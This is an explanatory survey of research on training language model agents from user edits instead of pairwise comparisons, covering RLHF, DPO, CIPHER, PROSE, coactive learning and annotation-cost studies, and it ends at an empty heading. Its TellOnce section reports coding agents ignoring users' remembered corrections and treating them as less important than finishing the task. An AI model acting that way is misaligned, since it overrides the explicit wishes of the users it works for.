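# Learning from user edits and corrections as feedback for language model agents

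## What does an edit tell a model that a comparison does not?

Learning from user edits means improving a language model with the corrections people make to its drafts before they use them. Suppose an assistant summarises the notes of a planning meeting in a paragraph that gives the launch date as 12 May. The user breaks the paragraph into three bullet points, changes the date to 21 May and sends the result to colleagues. The user wasn't trying to teach the assistant anything, but the software now has both texts. The differences between them show that this user wanted a different date and, at least on this occasion, bullet points.

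Developers who train models to behave as people want mostly rely on pairwise comparisons rather than edits. In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two outputs and judges which is better. If both paragraphs had given the wrong date, 12 May, an annotator would have picked the more readable one. That choice would not have conveyed the right date, nor the bullet points unless one of the outputs happened to have them.

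### How comparisons train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

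Collecting preferences takes a lot of labor and money. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators rated their preference between the answers on a six-step scale and justified it in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, recruited through two data vendors, produced 40,476 usable samples. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for such data costs about $500,000.

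Much of the detail is then lost. Lambert notes that early work with an eight-step scale still reduced each judgement to a binary signal before training the reward model. People also choose inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs of responses after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Reward models therefore treat a choice as a matter of probability. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output y has a reward r(x, y) in its context x, and that a person prefers y' to y with probability

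P(y' ≻ y | x) = σ(r(x, y') − r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If every pair in the repeat test had the same reward difference, and each session were an independent draw, 68% agreement would mean that annotators choose the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. Training searches for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

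Only the difference between rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt changes no probabilities, so comparisons cannot show whether both outputs were good or both were poor. A single choice also doesn't reveal the rater's motive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt, where the rater's choice does not determine how much the rater valued caution and how much concision. The motive may even be a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions annotators who prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it sounds confident when it is wrong. Many comparisons over varied pairs can, however, distinguish such motives.

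### The edit record

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) began the formal treatment of edits to the drafts of language model agents. Its PRELUDE framework and CIPHER algorithm use edits to infer what a user wants without retraining the model. Each use of the assistant produces a record (x, y, y'). The context x is everything the model receives before it writes, including the request, any documents and perhaps the user's calendar. The draft y is the model's output, and y' is the text after the user has edited it. If the user changes nothing, y' = y.

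The size of the change is the edit distance, also called the edit cost: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns y into y'. Tokens are the words or word pieces into which software splits a text. With whole words as tokens, a one-line edit works out like this:

| Draft y | the | launch | is | planned | for | 12 | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited version y' | the | launch | is | (deleted) | on | 21 | May |
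| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is 3. Fewer edits would not be enough, because the two lines share only four tokens in the same order, and the other three of the draft's seven tokens must each be deleted or replaced. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance by the number of tokens in the draft so that long and short drafts can be compared. Here the result is 3/7, or about 0.43.

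Edit distance is a rough measure of the user's effort and an even rougher measure of how serious the draft's faults are. Correcting a wrong date and changing "for" to "on" each add 1 to the distance, though the wrong date is the more serious error. Moving a sentence to the top of an email takes a user a few seconds, but edit distance has no operation for moving text, so it counts every word of the sentence as one deletion and one insertion.

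### One record, three uses

Misra and colleagues observe that the record of a single edit contains three kinds of feedback that researchers normally study separately: an example to imitate, a preference and a cost. Each kind has a training method that suits it.

If y' is an example of what the model should have written, the natural method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that makes the model more likely to reproduce given target texts. SFT raises the average of log π(y' | x), where π(y' | x) is the probability that the model writes y' in context x. The draft y does not appear in this calculation. The model trains on the bulleted summary with the right date, but nothing marks the date as what was wrong. Every token of the target also counts equally, including the many the user left unchanged. An experiment in *HelpSteer3* hints at the trouble this can cause. Wang, Zeng and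 colleagues (2025) trained a model to revise responses using written feedback, with hired annotators' edits as training data, and the model often just copied the original response. They suspect it learned to copy as a shortcut because the annotators had kept most of the original tokens. A model that writes y' from x alone has no draft to copy, but the unchanged tokens still make up most of what it learns from.

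One can instead take the edit as a judgement that y' is better than y. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. For each record it increases

log σ( β log[π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] ).

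This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the reward replaced by β times the log of a probability ratio. The constant β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model.

An edit is not a comparison, though, and it takes an argument to show that the formula applies. Misra and colleagues supply one. They write q(y' | x, y) for the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y', and π* for the ideal model, which keeps expected edit cost low without straying far from π_ref. Their key assumption, the balance equation, is

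q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π*(y' | x) / π*(y | x).

The equation means that if the ideal model would write y' three times as often as y, then users who receive y are three times as likely to change it to y' as users who receive y' are to change it to y. A given pair of texts can enter the log because the model drafted y and the user changed it to y', or because the model drafted y' and the user changed it to y. When these two cases are weighted by their probabilities, the chance that y' is the preferred text is the logistic function of a single quantity, the difference in expected edit cost between y and y' divided by β. Expected edit cost therefore acts as a negative reward. The equation is a strong assumption. It fails for a user who sometimes adds a greeting to an email but never deletes one, because it then requires an ideal model that never leaves the greeting out.

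The remaining option is to use RL to train the model to write drafts that need little editing, with the edit distance as the penalty. The edit distance is unknown for a draft that no user has seen, so developers first fit a model on past records to predict it for a draft y in context x. Misra and colleagues analysed this method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

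The choice of method matters most for drafts that users leave unedited. SFT treats such a draft as one more target. DPO learns nothing from it, because the two terms in its loss cancel when y' = y. Methods that treat edits as a cost to minimize assign the draft a cost of zero, the best possible score.

### The case for edits

Gao and colleagues argue that annotators' comparisons are expensive, whereas edits arise whenever people use a writing assistant. An assistant normally shows one output, which is why they say in their conference slides that comparison feedback "rarely occurs in practice". This slightly overstates the case, since Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that offers a user two completions to choose from. Edits do accumulate in deployed products. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) worked with 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial product that drafts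 medical notes, which clinicians correct before filing.

Another argument for edits, made by Misra and colleagues, is that a user who needs the email or summary has a stake in getting it right, so one can assume the edits are of reasonable quality, whereas hired annotators do an artificial task and their work needs checking. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, similarly argues that trained annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. A user's stake is a reason to expect good edits, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Misra and colleagues could measure the quality of real users' edits, because both simulated users with language models told to edit drafts as a person with given preferences would.

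The better argument, to my mind's eye of any reader who has marked an essay, is about location.

Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3* that a low accuracy score on a response of several thousand words does not show where the mistake is. An edit shows the location and usually supplies the correction. In the meeting summary, the edit replaces a single token with the right date.

Edits and comparisons can be combined. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had annotators choose between responses and then improve the one they chose. This gave some prompts three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. However, the annotators were editing as part of their job and had no use of their own for the text.

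### The doubts

Editing takes effort. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The usual reply is that current drafts need only small repairs, but effort also affects which repairs people make. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues found that annotators who ignored the written feedback and edited as they saw fit shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 32. They attribute the shortening partly to deleting being easier than writing. A user in a hurry has the same incentive, and may well leave a mediocre draft unchanged, in which case the log shows an edit distance of zero.

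An edit also comes without an explanation. The user who made three bullet points may want them in every summary, or only in summaries for these colleagues, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that edits are implicit and can be interpreted in different ways. A user may also change several things in one text for different reasons. Jeong and colleagues therefore split clinicians' changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that a single intention explains. The meeting summary contains two, one to the layout and one to the date. The reason for the new date is also unclear. The notes may have given 21 May and the model misread them, or the user may have heard the new date on the telephone. In the second case the edit is ungrounded, meaning that nothing in the model's context supports it, and the model could not have produced it by reading more carefully.

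Some edits improve the text only for the person who made them. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that logs corrections made by real support staff. The system's developers check each corrected note before training on it, because some corrections reflect one person's taste or the needs of one case.

An edit may be partial. A user may fix the date in a draft but send it with a clumsy sentence unchanged. The edited version is better than the draft but still not good, so it may be a poor target for imitation.

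### Coactive learning

An older line of work started from partial corrections. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed a model of interaction in which a system presents an object and the user returns a slightly better one, though not necessarily the best possible. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D, one can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other order might be better still. Their other examples were a customer who rents a different film from the one recommended, and a reader who corrects part of a machine translation.

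In symbols, the user has a utility function U, which the system never observes, and the feedback satisfies U(x, y') > U(x, y). To state how much better y' has to be, they call feedback α-informative if

U(x, y') − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)],

where y* is the best possible object and α lies between 0 and 1. If a draft is worth 4 to the user and the best text 10, an α of 0.25 requires an edited version worth at least 5.5. A further term allows for edits that fall short of this or make matters worse.

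In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) compare their model with the "dueling bandits" problem, the formal counterpart of pairwise comparison. In dueling bandits, the algorithm picks two options and learns which is better, whereas in coactive learning it picks one and the user supplies the other. They also tested the central assumption, that the user's option tends to be an improvement, with 16 undergraduates who answered ten questions using Google. Based on independent assessors' relevance ratings, the ranking inferred from a student's clicks was better than the one Google had shown on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. Most of the rest were ties in which the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicking takes much less effort than rewriting a paragraph, so applying the result to text edits would require further evidence.

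Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied coactive learning to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. The model writes a draft, the user improves it, and DPO trains the model on the pair. In RLHF both texts normally come from the model, so a good answer that the model rarely produces will rarely come up for comparison. A user who edits can write that answer in. The paper's regret bound and its tests against comparisons both build on this guidance from users. The bound limits how far the system's outputs fall short of the best ones on average.

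## How can an agent learn a user's preferences from edits without retraining?

An agent can adapt to a user without retraining by putting what it has learned into its prompt, since a language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights. In PRELUDE, a framework by Gao and colleagues, the agent turns past edits into a short description of the user's preferences, such as "bullet points, informal", and adds it to the prompt for the next draft.

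In each round t, the user supplies a context x_t. The agent infers a preference description f_t from the records of earlier rounds and uses it to write a draft y_t. The user then edits the draft into y'_t, which gives an edit cost c_t. The agent aims to minimize the total edit cost c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T. There is no practice period, so edits to the poor early drafts count as much as later edits.

The framework assumes that a hidden preference f*_t drives all of the user's edits in each round, and that an agent that guessed this preference would leave the user as little editing as possible. The preference may vary with context, since people write differently to a relative than to a colleague, but a description must be able to capture it. The correction of the launch date in the planning summary from 12 May to 21 May does not fit this assumption, because no description of the user's taste would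 have led the agent to the right date.

Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving the model frozen. Retraining a model like GPT-4 separately for millions of users would be very expensive. Developers also test a model for safety before release, and the results may no longer hold once its weights change. Training only a small add-on for each user lowers the cost but leaves the safety problem. The safety argument is limited, though, because a learned description of the user's preferences also changes how the model behaves, and nobody tested the model with that description in its prompt. A clearer advantage is that users can read the description and correct it if it is wrong.

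### CIPHER step by step

CIPHER is the algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose for finding the description. Each round has six steps:

1. CIPHER converts the context into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. It retrieves the k past contexts whose vectors are closest to the new one, along with the description stored for each.
3. It asks the language model to merge these descriptions into one, f_t. If k = 1, there is nothing to merge.
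4. It adds f_t to the prompt, and the model writes the draft.
5. It measures the edit distance once the user has finished. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ, it asks the model which preference best explains the change from y_t to y'_t, and the answer becomes the description for this round. Otherwise it keeps f_t.
6. It stores the description with the context's vector.

Without the threshold, a model asked to explain a tiny edit would output that the user has no preference, when the edit was probably tiny because the description worked.

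Suppose Ana uses such an assistant for email, with k = 5, δ = 2 and whole words as tokens. She writes to her friend Sam, then to her friend Priya.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Description used | (none) | informal, no closing |
| Draft | Dear Sam, my train is delayed. I will arrive at eight. Kind regards, Ana | Hi Priya, dinner has moved to Friday. See you there! |
| Edited version | Hi Sam, my train is late. I will arrive at eight. | Hi Priya, dinner has moved to Friday. See you then! |
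| Edit distance | 5 | 1 |
| Description stored | informal, no closing | informal, no closing |

In round 1 the history is empty, so the agent writes in its default style. Ana replaces two words and deletes three. The edit distance of 5 exceeds the threshold, so the model infers a description from the edit. In round 2 CIPHER retrieves that description, Ana changes one word, and the description stays the same. It would also have stayed the same if Ana had sent the draft without reading it. If she now writes to her manager, the agent has only descriptions from emails to friends. The draft will open with "Hi", and Ana will have to correct it before the agent has anything better to retrieve.

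### The experiment

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 served as both the agent and the simulated user. The summaries drew on five sources and the emails on four, and the simulated user had a separate preference for each source. Wikipedia articles were to be summarized as brief bullet points, for instance, and news articles as playful stories for young children. The agent was not told which source a document came from.

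The simulated user was first asked whether the draft suited the preference, and edited it only if the answer was no. Without this first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that already suited the preference.

The table gives the total edit cost over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. Where Gao and colleagues tried several versions of a method, the table shows the best version for each task.

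| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for everything, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description for everything, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt, model first states the preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
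| True preference given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learns nothing. Compared with the best competing method for each task, the reductions were about 14% and 65%. For the average summary, the simulated user changed 241 tokens with no learning, 165 with CIPHER, and 33 when the agent had the true preference. CIPHER therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between no learning and having the true preference for summaries, and more than three quarters of it for emails.

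Using a single preference description for all contexts made summaries worse than using none. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wrong description pushes the draft further from what the user wants than the default style would. The best version of CIPHER for summaries used about 300,000 input and output tokens, compared with 150,000 for no learning and 800,000 for putting past edits in the prompt.

Most of CIPHER's failures on summaries came from the step that infers a description of the user's preferences from an edit. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences or a second-person narrative, even when the edits clearly showed it. Merging the retrieved descriptions lost more detail. When some contained "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged description often kept only "narrative". CIPHER's prompts may also contribute, since the inference prompt calls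 for a short phrase and includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used".

People took part in two small tests on summaries. In one, seven people from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs of texts. By majority vote, CIPHER's summary beat the one written with past edits in the prompt in 73% of pairs, but it won only about a quarter of the time against summaries written from the true preference. In the other test, three people edited 20 summaries. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those written from the true preference, and left 60% and 77% of them untouched, respectively. The results suggest that people apply a stated preference much as GPT-4 does. But because the researchers told participants in both tests which style to prefer, the results cannot show that people's own edits follow from preferences that fit into a short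 phrase, as PRELUDE assumes.

### Is PRELUDE a good test?

If PRELUDE measures what it should, an agent with a more accurate description of the user's preference should write drafts that need less editing. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving agents every possible subset of the true preference, from none of it to all of it, and correlating the accuracy of the description with the edit distance. A good test would give a correlation close to −1. They found −0.40 for summaries, 0.05 for emails and −0.35 across both tasks.

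Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues blame both measures, preference accuracy and edit distance. PRELUDE counts a description as accurate if it resembles the true preference more than it resembles the preference for any other source, so a partly right description scores the same as a perfect one. Edit distance varies widely between texts that satisfy the same preference. When they had GPT-4o write two haiku about hot dogs and one plain sentence, the edit distance from the first haiku was 17 to the second haiku and 16 to the plain sentence.

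The email results call for the most caution. Gao and colleagues report that only about 26% of the past emails CIPHER retrieved came from the same source as the new one, and picking at random among the four sources would give 25%. Yet the edit cost fell by 73%, and they offer no explanation. *PREDICT* reran PRELUDE and had a language model judge how clearly each text showed the true preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. Emails written with no description already scored 0.89, against 1.51 for emails written from the true preference. One possible explanation is that most default emails were nearly acceptable, so a small improvement could turn the simulated user's "no" into a "yes" and save an entire rewrite. But this doesn't explain why a single description for all emails reduced the edit cost so little.

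Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also object to the editing procedure. A yes-or-no question has no clear answer when a draft meets half of a preference. A draft that passes needs no edits, so the test cannot distinguish good drafts from excellent ones. Their most interesting objection is that the draft influences the edited version. In their example, an agent wrongly believes that the user likes a question-and-answer format and uses it to summarize an article on hot dogs. The simulated user, who wants a text for young children, makes the language childlike but leaves the questions in. The same simulated user included no questions when writing a summary from scratch.

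An agent that learned from this edit would find its own mistake still in the user's text and could treat it as a preference. This is a fair criticism of using edits as evidence. It is less clearly a flaw in the test, because real users probably also leave in a lot of text they would never have written themselves. Removing this effect would make the test cleaner but less realistic.

### Descriptions or past examples?

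Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed the effect by replacing PRELUDE with PLUME, which involves no editing. The agent and a user simulated by GPT-4o each write a summary or email from the same material, and the agent learns by comparing the two. PLUME therefore tests learning from a user's writing samples. It also gives the agent the user's identity, whereas in PRELUDE the agent has to work out which preference applies.

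PLUME also replaced PRELUDE's preferences, some of which were vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or described what a model does anyway ("clear"). Brevity also came up in four of PRELUDE's five summary sources. PLUME's preferences require things no model does by default, such as writing a film review in the style of old-time radio or a blatantly sarcastic email. A language model scores each text from −2 to 2 on every part of the true preference. The correlation between the quality of preference descriptions and the quality of texts rose to 0.76 with these scores and a similarity score for the descriptions.

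Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, used a version of PLUME to test a method called PROSE. Where CIPHER infers a description once and moves on, PROSE tries the description out. It writes a text from the description, compares the result with the user's text, revises the description and writes again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's earlier texts do not support. These are the average scores over both tasks and four language models:

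| Method | Score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, adapted to writing samples (better version) | 0.14 |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE | 1.07 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 1.37 |
| PROSE and past examples together | 1.49 |
| True preference | 1.83 |

Nearly two thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER comes from better-worded prompts, and the rest from repeated drafting and checking. On average, showing the model the user's past texts worked better than every inferred description, which counts against the whole approach. Past examples worked best for preferences about form, such as "write in the style of a tweet", because a model describing a tweet tended to list hashtags and emojis and miss the overall format. Descriptions worked better for tone, such as "be sharply critical". With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE scored slightly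 higher than past examples, 1.35 to 1.32, and used about a tenth as many prompt tokens. Sixteen people compared texts written for four of PLUME's preference sets and chose the combined method over past examples alone 69% of the time.

This result comes from texts that users wrote themselves, and it does not seem to hold for edits. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the same methods on PRELUDE, where a simulated user edits the agent's drafts, past examples hardly helped. The average edit distance for summaries was 108 with no learning, 104 with past examples, 34 with the better version of CIPHER and 9 with PROSE. For emails, past examples did slightly worse than no learning. This is probably because an edited text still contains much of the agent's own style, which makes it a poor example to copy. Comparing it with the draft shows which parts the user cared enough to change.

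### When preferences change

By 2026, research had moved from writing assistants that learn from edits to agents that take actions and learn from corrections in words. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user's preferences change. Its agent, PAHF, keeps written notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes do not settle it, the agent asks a question before acting. The user can correct the agent afterward ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), and it rewrites the relevant note.

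The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users in two settings: a household or office robot that fetches and places objects, and an online shopping assistant. The agents first learned each user's preferences, which the researchers then changed. After a second learning period, the agents faced new tasks without feedback. The table shows how many they completed correctly.

| Agent | Robot | Shopping |
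|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting, receives no corrections | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Receives corrections, never asks | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the robot setting, an agent that could ask questions but received no corrections did worse than one with no memory. Once it had a note that the user liked Coke, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking. Outdated notes did less harm in the shopping setting, but corrections still made a large difference. Liang and colleagues support this with a proof. If preferences change K times over T rounds, an agent that updates its notes after the first mistake following each change makes mistakes at most in proportion to K. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action and that the agent learns it at once.

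An edit is also a correction after the fact, so these results favour learning from edits in general. They also point to a weakness in CIPHER, which adds descriptions to its history and never removes any. If Ana decides to close her emails formally, the old descriptions of her preferences can still be retrieved. The merging step looks for the most common preference among the five retrieved descriptions, so those of the new preference have to outnumber the old ones before the drafts change.

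### Corrections that agents remember and still violate

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ignore correct notes about a user's preferences. They collected 32 long transcripts of one person's real work with coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the user corrected something the agent had done, such as leaving debug files behind. From 19 of these cases, they built new tasks with 29 checks and ran them on six models. The task prompts did not mention the preferences.

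| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that stores past corrections and retrieves relevant ones | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in its prompt | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in its prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a check on whether the agent followed them | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents violated 57.5% of the preferences. Some of these failures may be due to retrieval. But agents that had the relevant rules in their prompts still violated 46%, which retrieval cannot explain. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then forgot it over a long task, while others treated it as less important than finishing the job. The exact percentages reflect one person's habits and should not be read as general rates. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an even simpler failure, in which a coding agent had four relevant notes in its memory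 but did not consult the memory once in 114 turns.

TellOnce, a system proposed by Zhou and colleagues, turns lasting corrections into rules and, where possible, checks that the agent follows them. It creates a rule from "from now on, be more detailed" but not from "be detailed this time." It also records where each rule applies. A short program can enforce a word limit, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation. While the agent works, the system can block an action or send an answer back for revision. *MemoSync* (2026) leaves more of the enforcement to the user. After each run, it reports which remembered rules the agent violated, and the user can make a rule mandatory for the next run.

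Zhou and colleagues then tested TellOnce with simulated users on new tasks, after learning had stopped. On the benchmark ClawArena, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39% of answers with TellOnce, compared with 82% with the best competing memory system. When the agent received the same learned rules only as plain text, the figure was 56%, so the checks accounted for much of the improvement. Task success hardly changed. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in 69% of answers.

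They also compared their simulated user with the records of five real researchers, which few studies in this field have done. The simulation predicted 95% of the researchers' corrections and stayed silent in 94% of the cases where the researcher had said nothing. However, it identified the preference behind only 67% of the real corrections. A method that learns well from simulated users may therefore be learning preferences that differ from those of real users.

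TellOnce accepts a new rule only if it can quote the user's own words in support. When a user edits a draft without comment, there is nothing to quote. To enforce what Ana's edits imply, an agent would first have to infer the rule and its scope by comparing the original and edited drafts. CIPHER failed most often at this step.

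## Are edits cheaper and more informative than comparisons?

The case for edits rests on the claims that an edit is more informative to a model than a comparison and that it costs less to collect. These claims need separate evidence because an edit could well be more informative and also cost more.

### How much an improvement teaches

In coactive learning, α is the smallest share of the gap between the draft and the best possible text that an edit can be relied on to close. Tucker and colleagues use α to bound the system's regret, the average amount by which its drafts fall short of the best texts:

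average shortfall ≤ (average improvement + average ξ) / α.

The improvement is the value an edit adds to the draft, and ξ is the amount by which an edit falls short of the required fraction. If every edit closes at least half the gap between the draft and the best text, and the edits add 1 point on average, the drafts are on average at most 2 points short of the best texts.

The system shows the draft that it ranks highest, so every real improvement by a user reveals a pair of texts that it had ranked in the wrong order. As the system learns from these errors, users have less to improve, and the shortfall must shrink too. When the value of a text is a linear function of known features and there is no noise, the average shortfall over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, however many texts the system could write. Tucker and colleagues do not expect a similar formula for deep networks, so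 the theory doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn this quickly.

Comparisons are limited to what the model already writes. If it uses bullet points in one draft out of 100, only about one pair in 50 will include a bulleted draft, and an annotator can't ask for one in the other 49.

In CoRLL, Tucker and colleagues' algorithm for language models, the model writes k drafts for each prompt, and the user improves the one with the highest reward according to the model's own probabilities. DPO updates the model after each batch, typically of 64 pairs. The main experiments used k = 1 to save computation.

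Those experiments used simulated users and covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a chat assistant. For each task, the researchers first trained an expert model on existing human preference data. To imitate a user, the expert wrote five responses, and the simulation returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. For the comparisons, the model being trained wrote two responses, and a simulated annotator always chose the better one. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the untrained one.

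| Feedback | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Improved response | 67% | 59% |
| Improved response, including wrong pairs | 67% | 59% |
| Comparison of two drafts | 56% | 54% |

The wrong pairs arose when the simulation returned the best of the expert's five responses even though none of them beat the draft. Late in training, more than 35% of pairs were wrong for summaries and more than 45% for assistant replies, yet the win rates hardly changed. These errors were mild, though, because the returned response was the best of five from a good model, and a hurried user who introduces a factual mistake does more damage.

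The larger problem is that the simulated user replaced the draft with a whole new response instead of editing it, which would take a person far longer than choosing between two texts. The expert had also learned from a large set of human preferences, and each of its responses passed on some of that knowledge. The result supports the argument about guidance from users, but the experiment equalized only the number of pairs, not the human effort behind them.

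Tucker and colleagues simulated partial edits by having the expert rewrite only the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens of a draft. The model still improved, but they report only learning curves for these runs, without comparison feedback as a baseline. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, they varied the quality of the improved responses, and the model learned about as much from the weakest ones as from comparisons. The advantage of edits over comparisons therefore seems to depend on how much the user improves the draft.

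### Corrections by people

In an older experiment, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators corrected false statements in a model's descriptions of images, such as mentions of an object that was not there. The dataset had 1,400 descriptions, with an average of 2.65 corrected passages each. The researchers trained a model on the dataset with a version of DPO that gave corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones.

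The share of responses with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The share with a false statement of any kind fell less steeply, from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of that second drop came before the corrections were used, from training on an existing set of questions and answers about images, which lowered the share to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrected words helped a little, since the final share was 57.5% with ordinary DPO.

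Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 human rankings from another project, which reduced false statements about as much as roughly 200 corrections did. This is the best evidence here that a human correction can carry more information than a human comparison, although the two datasets may have differed in other ways. The paper doesn't report annotation times, so a correction could have taken ten times as long as a ranking.

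### What an edit costs

Edits that users make for their own purposes cost the developer almost nothing beyond storing and cleaning the data. When annotators edit texts for a dataset, the developer pays for their time. Timing studies have measured this paid work.

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared correcting machine translations with marking the wrong words. The ten participants were mostly translation students. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, but both kinds of feedback improved a translation model about equally. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the corrections, to match the effort of marking, most of the gain on one standard measure disappeared. They did not test comparisons, and they used a type of model that has since gone out of use.

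People who corrected translations left only 0.3% of sentences unchanged, whereas those who marked errors found nothing wrong in 26%. When asked to correct, people rewrote translations that were already adequate. They also overlooked errors that read smoothly. For example, the translation system changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the mistake. The draft influenced these people's edits as it did those of the simulated users in *PREDICT*.

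*onPanda* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. Three professional annotators at the Chinese company StepFun worked on 21 image-description prompts using three methods: ranking four responses, editing one response until it was acceptable, and correcting the first wrong token in a response and having the model rewrite everything after it.

| | Ranking | Editing | Shared |
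|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Workload, as rated by annotators (0–10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Editing took twice as long as ranking on a typical prompt, but the total time was almost the same because ranking was very slow on a few difficult prompts. Dividing the mean times by the yields shows that ranking was faster at producing preference pairs, at about 114 seconds per pair compared with 750 for editing. Editing was faster at producing acceptable responses, at about 711 seconds each compared with 1,300 for ranking. The pair count somewhat overstates ranking's advantage, because all six pairs come from one ordering of the same four texts.

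These figures are rough because the study used three annotators, 21 prompts and different software for each method. Yang and colleagues also did not train a model on the results. Still, the figures show that paid edits are not generally cheaper than comparisons. Edits are cheap only when they come from people who needed the text anyway.

Annotators can also point out problems and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), annotators chose the better of two long responses, marked the passages they liked or disliked in each, and said why. This took 455 seconds per pair of responses, against 419 for the choice alone. Annotators presumably spent much of this time reading, which both tasks require. The model then revised the disliked passages one at a time, and each revision supplied a preference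 pair.

Four people judged the trained models' outputs. On the Elo scale, which rates models by their wins and losses against each other, the model trained on revisions scored 1634 and the model trained on plain choices scored 1465. This 169-point difference corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. Still, the result suggests that much of an edit's value comes from knowing what is wrong, and that a person does not always have to write the edit.

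### Which training method suits edits?

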